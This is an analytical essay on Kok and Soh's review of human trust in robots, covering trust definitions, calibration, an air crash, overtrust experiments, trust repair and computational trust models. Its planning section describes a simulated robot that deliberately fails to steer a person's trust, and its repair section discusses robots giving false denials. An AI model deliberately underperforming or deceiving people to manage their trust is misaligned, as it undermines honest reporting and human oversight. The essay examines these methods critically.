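# Kok and Soh's review "Trust in Robots: Challenges and Opportunities"

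## What the review asks and how it defines trust

*Trust in Robots: Challenges and Opportunities* reviews research on why people do or don't rely on robots and how designers can bring that reliance to a sensible level. Bing Cai Kok and Harold Soh, computer scientists at the National University of Singapore, published it in *Current Robotics Reports* in September 2020. It belongs to human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots work and live together. Ergonomists had studied trust in automated machinery since the 1980s, but HRI researchers took up the subject in earnest only later. In *Trust*, a survey of experiments from 2018 and 2019, Law and Scheutz (2019) found that HRI researchers had not agreed on how to define trust or test for it.

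Kok and Soh ask whether people trust robots to live among them and, if not, whether engineers can build robots that win that trust. Nearly all of the article addresses the second question. Their concern is practical because clinics and classrooms already use social robots, and either too little or too much trust can do harm there. They give an air crash as an example of too little trust, and experiments in which people followed or let in a robot they had no good reason to rely on as examples of too much.

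The article starts with the robot's appearance and how its makers present it, then sorts what a robot can do during an interaction into four groups of increasing complexity. Heuristics are rules of thumb for particular events, such as apologising after a mistake. "Exploiting the process" means changing how the robot does a task without changing its goal, for instance by moving its arm to show what it cannot do. Computational trust models let the robot estimate a person's trust from their behaviour and act on the estimate. Theory of mind approaches also estimate the person's beliefs, desires and intentions. The article then identifies three open challenges: measuring trust outside the laboratory, connecting it to guarantees about robot behaviour, and modelling it in realistic settings.

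### A narrative review

This is a narrative review, in which two specialists chose the works they thought important and built an argument from them. It runs to thirteen pages, with 143 references and no methods section. Its one quantitative element is a map of the literature. Kok and Soh picked 72 papers on trust in robots by hand, then used the citation database OpenCitations to expand the set to 925. Each paper appears as a dot, with larger dots for papers cited more often. They read the map as showing that early work concentrated on measuring trust in automation and robots, and that later work branched into robot design, the control of several robots at once and, most recently, formal verification (proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property). The 72 starting papers may not be a fair sample, since Kok and Soh give no rule for choosing them, and the map would miss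 any line of research with no citation links to those papers.

In a systematic review, researchers fix their databases, search terms and exclusion rules in advance so that others can repeat the search. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025) does this for older adults. It gives the search strings for three databases and screens the results down to 47 papers, 24 of which used validated questionnaires. *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics* (Müller, Islertas and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies of trust among medical staff who had interacted with a robot, and found three. Three studies settle very little about trust, but the documented search gives good grounds for saying that the evidence is thin. Kok and Soh also write that very few works combine formal methods with human trust in robots, and that they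 found a single mention of measurement invariance (the property that a questionnaire measures the same thing in different groups or at different times). Those claims may well be right, but they rest on the two authors' wide reading rather than on a documented search.

A meta-analysis also pools the effect sizes of many experiments. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of uncanny-looking agents, draws on both a systematic review and a meta-analysis. In the systematic review, Campagna and Rehm report that 62% of studies emphasise the role of the robot's own characteristics. In the meta-analysis, Peter Hancock and colleagues found that those characteristics had the strongest influence on trust. The 62% describes what researchers emphasised, so only the pooled estimate is evidence of how much trust changes. Kok and Soh give neither kind of figure. For example, they report that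 an apology repairs trust after a failure of competence, which tells the reader that an experiment found the effect, but not how large it was or how often other experimenters failed to find it.

Kok and Soh set out to connect fields whose researchers rarely read each other's work, an aim better suited to a narrative review. They acknowledge existing reviews of trust repair, trust in automation, healthcare robots, measurement and probabilistic modelling, and distinguish their own by its use of psychometrics, formal verification, robot ethics and deep learning. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Khavas, 2021), published the following year, more conventionally sorts past work by research topic. Kok and Soh also chose their definition of trust to help connect fields, by making it fit the tools of another field.

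### From six definitions to one

Before defining trust, Kok and Soh distinguish robots from automated systems. A robot is an agent with a physical body that has to operate in noisy, changing surroundings, while an automated system may be a computer process with no body. They admit that the line is not sharp, and their own opening example, a wind-shear alarm at an airport, falls on the automation side. The distinction still matters because people can judge a robot by its appearance, and a robot that works among people must handle uncertainty and social situations that an alarm never faces. Findings about alarms and autopilots may therefore apply only partly to robots.

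Trust is a property of the person, held towards a particular robot, whereas trustworthiness is how far the robot deserves to be relied on. A person may therefore distrust a trustworthy robot or trust an untrustworthy one. A robot's reputation is the opinion of it that other people share, and one person's trust may differ from it. For example, a patient may trust a delivery robot even after hearing from everyone on the ward that it is hopeless.

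Kok and Soh find no unified definition of trust in the literature. They list six things that researchers have taken it to be: a belief, an attitude, an affective response (a feeling), a sense of willingness, a form of mutual understanding, and an act of reliance. The choice of definition affects what counts as trust in an experiment. For example, a nurse might let a robot carry medicines because the ward manager has ordered it, even though she expects the robot to drop them. She trusts the robot if trust is an act of reliance, but not if it is a belief in the robot's competence. The two definitions that Law and Scheutz found most often in recent experiments differ in this way. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See called trust an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. In 2011, Hancock and colleagues called it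 a reliance on influential others not to do one harm.

Kok and Soh describe their approach as "utilitarian." They pick the definition of trust that helps most in programming a robot, without trying to decide which definition is correct. They propose that an agent's trust in another agent is a "multidimensional latent variable" that mediates between past events and the first agent's later choice to rely on the second in an uncertain environment.

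The definition limits trust to an *uncertain environment*. If the robot could not fail, or if the person knew exactly when it would, the person would not need to trust it. In the three-part statement that leads up to the definition, Kok and Soh also require vulnerability, meaning that the person must have something to lose. The definition itself omits this requirement. Read literally, it also covers a spectator who idly guesses whether a robot will stack a block, which the longer statement would exclude.

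The review defines trust as multidimensional. A person may think a robot is capable but ill-intentioned, and a single trust score can hide that difference.

Trust is latent, meaning nobody can observe it directly. Researchers have to infer it from questionnaire answers, glances, or how often a person takes over the task from the robot.

In the definition, trust *mediates*, meaning that past events change trust and trust changes reliance. If the robot drops a cup, for example, the owner's trust falls, and next time the owner carries the cup. This is the boldest part of the definition because it makes a causal claim part of what "trust" means. Reliance also has other causes. A tired owner may let the robot carry the cups without trusting it more, and the nurse in the example above relies on her robot because she is under orders. Late in the article, Kok and Soh call for experiments to test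 whether trust mediates in this way.

The sixth definition on Kok and Soh's list treats trust as the choice to rely. This definition fails because reliance is an observable result of trust and so cannot be trust itself. Trust could still involve belief, attitude and feeling, since each could be one dimension of the hidden variable.

Defining trust as a variable is useful because engineers already have methods for estimating hidden quantities from visible ones. The main one is the probabilistic graphical model, a diagram of variables and their dependencies with probabilities attached. Once trust is a node in such a diagram, a robot can update its estimate each time the person steps in or holds back, and a planning algorithm can use the estimate to choose the next action. A definition of trust as "mutual understanding" gives a programmer much less to work with. No observation could show the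 review's definition to be false, so its value depends on whether models built on it predict when people will rely on robots.

Law and Scheutz distinguished performance-based from relation-based trust. Performance-based trust is confidence that a robot is reliable and competent at its task without supervision. Relation-based trust is confidence in it as a social agent that is sincere and ethical. A factory robot in a closed room needs only the first kind. People might welcome a companion robot in a nursing home because they have the second kind of trust in it, but still not let it sort the residents' pills. Kok and Soh's definition can include both kinds as dimensions of one variable, but researchers can use it without saying which dimension an experiment measured. Law and Scheutz complained of this confusion. Among their 33 papers, they found only one with a behavioural measure of purely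 relation-based trust, in which the experimenters asked people to tell a robot an embarrassing story and give it login details for a website. The definition's references to past events and reliance most easily fit a robot with a track record at a task, but they also fit the embarrassing story if confiding in a robot counts as relying on it.

### Calibration and its missing scale

Kok and Soh define overtrust and undertrust by comparing trust with trustworthiness. Overtrust is more trust than the robot's trustworthiness warrants, undertrust is less, and calibration means making trust and trustworthiness match. They do not recommend that designers simply maximise trust.

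Suppose a robot fetches the right item 70% of the time. One user expects 90% and so overtrusts it by 20 percentage points, while another expects 40% and undertrusts it by 30. Whether these errors lead to a worse choice depends on how well the users would do the job by hand. If either would get it right 80% of the time, the first user hands the job to the robot, expecting 90%, and gets 70%. The second does it by hand and gets 80%, despite having the larger error. If either would get it right only 50% of the time, the overtrusting user is right to hand the job over, and the undertrusting one loses 20 points by keeping it. So a person with badly calibrated trust can still rely on a robot at the right moments, and an observer who sees only the reliance cannot tell that the trust is badly calibrated.

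The arithmetic works because the example expresses trust and trustworthiness as probabilities of success at the same task. A 70% success rate at fetching items does not show how well the robot would handle medicines. Law and Scheutz make this dependence on the task explicit by treating trust as a five-place relation, in which a person trusts an agent to do a certain thing in a certain context at a certain time.

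Kok and Soh give no common scale for comparing a person's trust with a robot's trustworthiness. Their figure on calibration is a conceptual diagram of the mismatch between the two, and they define trustworthiness only as a property of the agent, without saying how to measure it in units that match a person's trust. Treating trust as multidimensional makes the comparison harder, because each dimension would need its own counterpart in the robot. A success rate will often work for competence, but it is much less clear what number would correspond to a person's belief that the robot means well.

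A questionnaire score alone cannot establish overtrust or undertrust in Kok and Soh's sense, because both terms compare a person's trust with how well the robot works. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, set cut-offs for a nine-item questionnaire on trust in technology, scored from 1 to 5. A mean of 2.30 or below counts as undertrust and 3.61 or above as overtrust. They obtained these limits from online surveys of 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 people about biometric payment. Respondents watched a short video, filled in the questionnaire and then described their trust in words, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers took the top answer as a sign of overtrust and the bottom one as a sign of undertrust. They did not measure how well either system worked, so a score of 4 counts as overtrust even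 if the system is nearly flawless, and a 3 counts as adequate trust even if it is useless. They warn that the ranges are a first guide and that the extreme answers are indicative anchors only.

### Later use

Beltrão and colleagues also cite the 2020 review directly, together with Lee and See and with Hancock's meta-analysis, for the view that trust is an attitude that mediates interactions and shapes reliance. Kok and Soh's definition includes the mediating role, but they listed "attitude" as one of the rival terms and defined trust as a latent variable instead. Other authors still use Lee and See's wording. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an experiment on trust repair, uses it to define trust, and *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) describes the attitude view as still prevalent in HRI. Gul and colleagues cite Kok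 and Soh in passing, as one of several sources for the importance of trust to the acceptance of social robots.

Masala and Giorgi (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, rely more heavily on the review, citing it alone for the statement that research has moved on from the causes and effects of trust to how robots can gain, calibrate and maintain it. They then describe two experiments with older adults, both of which are still about causes. In the first, trust fell after a robot made an error in giving out medicine, despite its friendly manner and touch. In the second, a robot gave some people only information about food supplements and gave others a recommendation. When the subject turned to medicines, those who had heard only information trusted the robot less, while those who had heard a recommendation continued to trust it. As Masala and Giorgi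 describe the experiments, the robot did not estimate anyone's trust or adjust its behaviour to it in either one.

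## An air crash and experiments on overtrust and lost trust

### USAir Flight 1016

Kok and Soh open their review with the crash of USAir Flight 1016. On 2 July 1994, the plane flew into wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, while trying to land at Charlotte, North Carolina. It hit trees and a house, and 37 of the 57 people on board died. According to Kok and Soh, the airport's wind-shear alarm gave three warnings, but the air traffic controller distrusted the alarm and passed on only one, which never reached the plane.

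The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Flight Into Terrain During Missed Approach* (1995), supports only part of this account. Three of the alarm's wind sensors were signalling about a minute and a half before the crash, and the controller warned the crew about only the one at the north-east boundary. He had also given them the wind at the centre of the airfield, but as an ordinary reading. The cockpit voice recorder picked up the north-east warning, so it did reach the plane, though the pilots may not have taken it in. Three seconds later a second controller announced a wind-shear alert to all aircraft, on a frequency that Flight 1016's crew could not hear. Kok and Soh, or a source they relied on, may have confused the two messages.

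The NTSB's analysis of air traffic control does not mention distrust. The Board believed that the controllers "chose to ignore the alarm", which would fit with distrust. But it also found that the controller handling Flight 1016 was unaware of the centrefield alert and of the alerts at several sensors, and a controller cannot distrust an alert without noticing it. The Board blamed poor communication in the tower, a supervisor who did not ensure that his controllers knew about the alerts, and rules that left each controller to judge which weather was worth reporting. The claim that the controller distrusted the alarm is therefore a shaky inference.

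If he did distrust it, he had some reason to. Staff at the Federal Aviation Administration had complained in 1993 that the system reported winds inaccurately, and a study after the crash found that obstacles sheltered two of its sensors. Microbursts are violent downdraughts that cause the most dangerous wind shear. The system was a stopgap that its designers expected to detect 62% of them, with a 7% probability of false alerts. The planned replacement would detect 97%, with 4% false alerts.

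The 62% figure is a reason to doubt that the wind is safe when the alarm is silent, but not a reason to ignore the alarm when it sounds. Whether to believe an alert depends on the false-alert figure, and the NTSB's wording leaves the meaning of that figure unclear. If 7% of alerts were false, a controller should have believed nearly all of them. If 7% was instead the chance of an alert in harmless wind, false alerts could still have outnumbered true ones, because microbursts are rare. An engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology testified that the system behaved normally for its type on the day of the crash. Even so, the sensor nearest the plane's runway was 0.7 knots short of its alert threshold about a minute before the crash, and it gave its first alert only after the plane had hit the ground.

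The NTSB named four probable causes, and three concerned the crew. The pilots continued their approach into a severe storm, recognised the wind shear too late, and failed to hold the nose angle and engine thrust they needed to escape. The fourth was the lack of timely hazard information from air traffic control. According to the Roanoke Times' *Crew, Controller Errors Blamed for N.C. Crash* (1995), the Board thought the crash would probably not have happened if any one of the four had been absent. This is consistent with Kok and Soh's suggestion that passing on all three warnings might have prevented the crash. But the pilots could see the storm on their radar, and the captain had remarked on the "chance of shear". The pilots' union complained that the Board gave too little weight to the mistakes on the ground.

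The plane also had its own wind-shear alarm, which never sounded. To avoid nuisance alerts, its designers had made it less sensitive while the wing flaps were moving, as they were at the time. The NTSB calculated that the alarm should still have sounded 3 to 4 seconds before impact, and that it would have sounded 8 to 9 seconds before impact without the reduced sensitivity. Limiting false alerts helps keep crews from learning to ignore an alarm, but in this case it also reduced the warning time the alarm could provide.

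The crash also involved too much reliance on a person, the captain. As the plane climbed away, he ordered the first officer to push the nose down, probably because he had become disoriented in the rain. The first officer obeyed without question at about 350 feet. In simulations, lowering the nose did more than anything else to keep the plane from escaping.

### Following a robot through smoke

Kok and Soh cite two experiments on overtrust, one on a fire evacuation and the other on dormitory security. They swap the reference numbers, so a reader who looks up one study finds the other.

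In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) first had each participant follow a robot to a room under ordinary conditions. For half of them, the robot took an obviously roundabout route. The experimenters then produced artificial smoke and set off fire alarms, and the robot pointed the way out. All 26 participants followed it, including everyone it had just guided badly.

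Because everyone followed the robot, the experiment shows only that any drop in trust from bad guidance was too small to change what people did. The sample was also small. If 13 out of 13 people follow a robot, the true rate among such people could still be as low as about 75%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The team also ran small follow-up trials with more blatant failures. In one, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room with no visible exit. Two went in, two stayed beside the robot until the experimenters fetched them, and two took the safe way out, through the door they had used to enter. CBS News reported that participants were less likely to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency.

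### Letting a robot into a dormitory

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, studied people who did not know they were in an experiment. They placed a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories, where signs told residents not to let strangers follow them in. A hidden operator drove the robot and had it ask passers-by to let it in or, in some trials, out. In a third version, the robot carried a box of cookies and was labelled with the branding of an invented delivery company, Robot Grub. The 72 trials involved 108 people.

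| Robot's request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Delivery robot asks to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The disguise made the clearest difference, raising the share of individuals who let the robot in from 19% to 76%. Almost everyone who met the disguised robot said afterwards that it was delivering cookies, while people who met the plain robot often said they couldn't tell what it was for.

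Groups were also much more likely than individuals to let the plain robot in. Part of that gap is expected, because a group needs only one willing person to hold the door. If each person independently had a 3 in 16 chance of helping, about 34% of pairs and 56% of groups of four would let the robot in. In the experiment, 71% of the groups did, so being in a group probably did make people more willing, although 14 groups give only a rough estimate.

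Booth and colleagues had expected people to be more willing to help the robot leave than enter, because only entry threatens security. Individuals did help it leave about twice as often, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that people were equally likely to do either. That conclusion is too strong, because with only 26 individuals in the comparison, a real difference of that size could easily have failed to reach significance.

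### Trust, obedience or curiosity

Both teams observed what people did and inferred what they believed. Booth and colleagues defined overtrust as an unfounded belief that the robot does not mean to deceive and carries no risk, but then counted every successful entry as overtrust. In 15 trials, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. Someone who thinks a robot may be a bomb does not believe that it carries no risk, so by that definition these people did not overtrust it. Some may have thought of a bomb only afterwards, when an interviewer asked about their concerns. Others may have assumed, as Booth and colleagues suggest, that someone else would deal with the danger. One woman said she let the delivery robot in only to share the video on Snapchat.

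Trust still seems to have had some effect. People who said they trusted autonomous systems more were more likely to help, with a correlation of 0.38, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. But the interviewers asked about trust after the encounter, so having helped a robot may have influenced the answers.

It is also unclear whether people trust robots more than they trust each other. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 US government test in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The dormitory experiment did not test a human stranger carrying cookies, so it cannot show whether students would have held the door for a person just as often.

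People in the evacuation may well have followed the robot out of obedience rather than trust. The researchers thought that people saw it as an authority figure. It carried a sign reading "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT" that lit up during the evacuation, and several participants gave the sign as a reason for following. The delivery company's branding may have had a similar effect. People can infer from a label that an organisation has given the robot a job, and they may have trusted the organisation more than the robot. That would also explain why the robot's bad performance minutes earlier had so little effect.

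Participants may also have doubted that the danger was real, because they knew they were in an experiment and could reasonably assume that the researchers would keep them safe. Gul and colleagues describe a study in which people followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in research. The dormitory experiment avoids this problem, since nobody there had signed up for a study, but it had no fire and little obvious personal danger. The evacuation team admitted in a press release from GTRI, Georgia Tech's applied research institute, that they did not know why people trust or distrust machines.

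Independent replication would help, but there has been little of it. In 2021, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues wrote in *Overtrusting robots* that little research existed on what happens when people trust robots too much, and that the field lacked a shared framework for studying it. Alan Wagner, one of the evacuation researchers, has continued the work, and in a 2024 lecture summary, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, he still concluded that people tend to overtrust robots and rely on them when they should not. His later work adds to the evidence, but it comes from the original team. The two experiments Kok and Soh cite show that people will sometimes rely on a robot with no good reason to, which is enough to warn designers, but they do not show that misplaced trust is the cause.

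### Appearance, expectations and conduct

Kok and Soh next consider how a robot's design affects people's trust before the robot has done anything. People tend to find robots more trustworthy the more humanlike they are, but this trust dips when a robot looks almost human. The dip, called the "uncanny valley", disappears once people cannot tell the robot from a person. Booth and colleagues cite an experiment in which people expected an autonomous car to drive more competently the more humanlike features it had.

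It is hard to say how much a robot's appearance affects trust compared with its performance. In their meta-analysis, Hancock and colleagues ranked the robot's characteristics first among the influences on trust, but, as *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics* explains, these include appearance and personality as well as reliability. The ranking therefore does not show that reliability matters more than appearance or personality.

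People often overestimate a social robot before they use it, then lose more trust than they need to when it disappoints them. Designers can reduce the gap between expectation and performance by describing the robot's abilities accurately beforehand. They can also use an algorithm to find the robot's "critical states", situations in which the choice of action strongly affects the outcome, and show users what the robot would do in them. A few seconds of watching a self-driving car meet a pedestrian reveal much more about it than an hour of watching it on an empty road. Viewers have good reason to trust the car more if it brakes and less if it doesn't.

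A robot can also show its limits as it works. In one experiment Kok and Soh describe, people found a robot more trustworthy when it used arm movements to convey what it could not do. For example, a robot that cannot lift a heavy pan might visibly strain at it instead of standing still, so its owner can see what it is trying to do and why it is failing. Higher ratings alone do not show that this calibrates trust, so a better test is whether the owner stops giving the robot heavy pans but keeps giving it light ones.

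Kok and Soh also report that people trusted robots more when the robots explained their actions, expressed emotion or admitted vulnerability. An explanation can help a person predict what the robot will do next, but an expression of emotion may not, since a designer can add it to a good robot or a bad one.

### Prompts against overtrust

Most of these methods raise trust, but Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada tried to correct it when it was too high. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), 116 people took part in an online task, inspecting roads for potholes with a simulated drone. They could leave the inspection to the drone or do it themselves, and the drone became less reliable in some weather. The system monitored their choices and gave a cue to reconsider when someone kept relying on the drone in conditions where it did badly. Okamura and Yamada tried four kinds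 of cue and found that simple ones, given at the right moment, significantly improved people's choices about when to rely on the drone.

This is closer to calibration than anything in the evacuation or dormitory experiments, because the researchers controlled how well the drone worked and could tell when relying on it was a mistake. But the method requires the system to detect when it is performing worse than the person could. A drone can check the weather, but a robot that fails for reasons it cannot detect would give no cue, and people might take its silence as reassurance. A cue also might not have helped in the evacuation, where people had already seen the robot guide badly and followed it anyway.

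### Repair after a failure

When a robot fails, people may lose more trust in it than the failure warrants. Kok and Soh recommend matching the robot's response to the kind of failure. An apology suits a failure of competence, but if people think the robot acted on purpose, denying that intent works better.

That advice rests on an experiment by Sarah Sebo, Priyanka Krishnamurthi and Brian Scassellati, *"I Don't Believe You"* (2019), in which 82 people played a competitive game against a robot that made a promise and broke it. The robot presented the breach as a failure of either competence or integrity, then either apologised or denied responsibility. Kok and Soh report the results of a trust questionnaire, on which the effect of an apology or a denial depended on the kind of failure. They leave out that participants were significantly more likely to retaliate against the robot in the game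 when it presented the breach as a failure of integrity and then denied responsibility, which is the combination Kok and Soh recommend. Following their advice might therefore improve a robot's questionnaire scores but make its users angrier.

Later work has found less support for denial. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of the four fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials consistently worked worst. In the 2025 experiment on facial and audio expressions, an apology restored less than half of the trust lost after a failure. In the medication-error experiment that Masala and Giorgi describe, friendliness did not make up for the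 loss either.

People should not fully regain trust in a robot that keeps failing, so incomplete trust repair may be the right result. How much trust should return depends on how well the robot will work from then on, which a score for restored trust does not measure. Suppose a delivery robot drops a tray because of a loose wheel. If an engineer has since tightened the wheel, people who stay wary are undertrusting the robot, and an apology that explains the fix gives them a reason to rely on it again. If nobody has tightened it, the same apology encourages people to rely on a robot that may drop another tray.

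The main objection to much of the work that Kok and Soh recommend is that many of the methods raise trust whether or not the robot deserves it. A false denial is the clearest case, because it works only if people believe something untrue. Kok and Soh answer that they aim for appropriate trust, not maximum trust. That is the right goal, but several of their methods do not serve it. Showing users a robot's critical states and warning them when its performance drops give people evidence about how well it works. A humanlike face gives no such evidence, and an apology does so only if it comes with news of a repair. An experimenter could test any of these methods on two robots, one reliable and one not. A method that calibrates trust should widen the gap in how much people rely on the two robots, while one that only raises trust would increase reliance on both.

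## Mathematical models of a person's trust

If a robot could measure how much a person trusts it, it could choose when to reassure them and when to warn them. Asking the person every few seconds would interrupt the work, so engineers have built models that estimate trust from what the robot can observe. In these models, trust rises when the robot succeeds and falls when it fails, and the main sign of trust is whether the person takes over. Soh helped develop several of the models that the review recommends, including those below on planning, transfer between tasks, and capability and intention.

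### OPTIMo

Kok and Soh trace the main line of work to OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, which Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek of McGill University published in 2015. The model covers one person supervising one robot that works mostly on its own. Xu described it in full in a doctoral thesis, *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016).

OPTIMo divides time into short windows, typically three seconds long, and gives trust a value between 0 (complete distrust) and 1 (absolute trust) in each. For every window, the robot records how well it performed, whether the person intervened, and whether they had some other reason to intervene, such as a change of route. The person also occasionally presses a button to report that their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, or rates their trust on a scale.

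The robot begins each update by predicting the new level of trust from the old one:

new trust = old trust + *a* + *b* × performance + *c* × change in performance

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* differ from person to person. The model adds random noise, so it predicts a range of possible values, each with a probability. The robot then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to update these probabilities based on what the person did. If they took over for no outside reason, low trust becomes more probable. The updated probabilities are the starting point for the next window.

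For example, in the model fitted to one participant, trust rose by 0.0064 in each window of good performance. It fell by 0.0118 when the robot first failed and by another 0.0089 in each further window of failure. With trust steady at 0.80, the modeled chance that this person would intervene was 99.6%, while at 0.90 it was close to zero. An intervention by this person would therefore be strong evidence that trust was below about 0.84 or had just dropped.

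Xu tested the model on 21 roboticists who supervised a simulated drone as it followed roads, forest paths and coastlines. They could take over with a gamepad, and they rated their trust after each of ten short sessions. Xu fitted the model to each person's first five sessions and used it to predict the ratings in the last five. The typical error was 0.16 with three-second windows and 0.12 with one window per session. An older model, fitted to each person using only the drone's failures, had an error of 0.32. Another version of that older model had an error of 0.14, but it pooled everyone's data and used an outside measure of the drone's performance that a working robot would not have.

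These results are encouraging but limited. The predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of participants, though with five ratings per participant, only a very strong correlation could have been significant. The button presses also fed into the predictions, so the test does not show how well OPTIMo would predict trust from interventions alone. Xu also asked participants to set aside doubts about the robot's intentions, so the test covers only trust in its competence.

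### A worked example

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) proposes a simpler model, which Kok and Soh list among the extensions of OPTIMo. It describes trust with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Expected trust is α / (α + β). Each success adds a fixed amount to α and each failure adds a fixed amount to β, and the two amounts can differ.

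Suppose that someone starts with both totals at 2, and that a success adds 1 while a failure adds 2. These numbers are illustrative.

| Event | α | β | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Three successes | 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| One failure | 5 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Five more successes | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |

One failure erases about three-quarters of the trust gained from three successes, and the robot needs five more successes to regain it. As events accumulate, each new one changes trust less and trust stabilizes, as earlier experiments had found.

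Trust may settle at the wrong level. If a robot succeeds 80% of the time, this person's trust will settle at about 0.67, because failures count twice as much as successes. With equal weights, it would settle at 0.80. If trust here means the expected rate of success, the person will keep undertrusting the robot however long they work with it.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task with drones. For most of them, failures affected trust more than successes did. The model's typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.139 for OPTIMo, but Guo and Yang had removed the intervention data that OPTIMo was designed to use, so that every model used only the drones' record. The beta model also received ten trust ratings from each person at the start and another after every ten trials, and its error grew when the ratings were further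 apart.

The model did not fit some participants. Guo and Yang sorted people into three groups: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the expected pattern; "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. One of the two measures they used for sorting was the model's prediction error, so "Bayesian" partly means "well predicted by this model".

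### Planning around trust

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that uses its estimate of a person's trust to choose its actions. The paper models trust as the hidden part of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing actions with incomplete information. The robot keeps a probability for each level of trust, from 1 to 7. For each action, it works out the likely reward, how the action would change the person's trust, and what the person's response would reveal about that trust. It then chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward, even if that means less reward at first.

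They tried this on a table-clearing task. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and picks up the object. The team scores points as follows:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle (three) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

Someone who wants the highest score should leave the glass to the robot only if they think it has at least a 75% chance of success. The threshold is about 67% for the can, and any chance is enough for a bottle. So a robot can show its skill on the bottles even to a person who barely trusts it.

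Chen and colleagues fitted their model of human behaviour to data collected online from 222 people. A version in which trust affected the decision to step in fitted the data only slightly better than one without trust (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4). The version with trust also had more adjustable parameters, which could account for part of the improvement.

They then compared the trust-planning robot with a short-sighted one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first. The trust-planning robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants working with the trust-planning robot stepped in 54% less often when it went for the can and 31% less often when it went for the glass. In a laboratory experiment with a real robot and 20 people, participants working with the trust-planning robot never stepped in for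 the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Teams with the trust-planning robot scored significantly higher in both experiments.

Average trust over the whole task was about the same with either robot. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes affect trust more, so the short-sighted robot gained a lot of trust whenever someone let it take the glass at the start. The trust-planning robot did better because it had earned trust by the time it needed it. The experiments did not include a robot that always took the safest objects first. Such a robot might have scored just as well, so the results are stronger evidence for building trust before a risky step than for estimating trust along the way.

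The robot never failed in these experiments, but Chen and colleagues also simulated one that drops the glass 90% of the time. The team loses 7.8 points on average if the person lets it try, so the person should step in. The researchers allowed this robot to fail on purpose and cut the reward for each bottle to 0.3 points. The robot then plans to reach for the can first, to test the person's trust. If the person lets it take the can, it infers that trust is high, deliberately fails with the bottles, and only then reaches for the glass. Failing with all three bottles gives up 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to step in before the robot takes the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this robot averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that planned to maximise trust.

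The robot's deliberate failure with bottles clearly supports Kok and Soh's view that designers should not simply maximise trust, which Khavas and colleagues (2020) share in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. However, it is a poor example of calibration, because the person learns to distrust the robot with bottles, which it handles well, so that they will distrust it with the glass. A robot that could speak might instead tell the person that it is bad with glasses. Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate failure on people, and the plan works only if distrust spreads from bottles to glasses as the model assumes.

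### Trust across tasks

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, measured how much trust in a robot transfers from one task to another. They showed 32 people a robot succeeding twice or failing twice, and asked them before and after how much they trusted it with three other tasks. Some tasks involved a real household robot that fetched objects and moved around a room, and the rest involved a self-driving car in virtual reality that parked and drove through junctions.

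Trust changed most for tasks similar to those people had watched. After seeing the household robot fetch things, for example, people changed their minds more about whether it could fetch something else than about whether it could find the door, though trust changed for dissimilar tasks too. Success with a hard task also raised trust in the robot for easier tasks much more than success with an easy task raised it for harder ones. In the driving trials, trust in an easier task ended up 1.25 points from trust in the task people had watched, on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks than to easier ones, but that result was not statistically significant.

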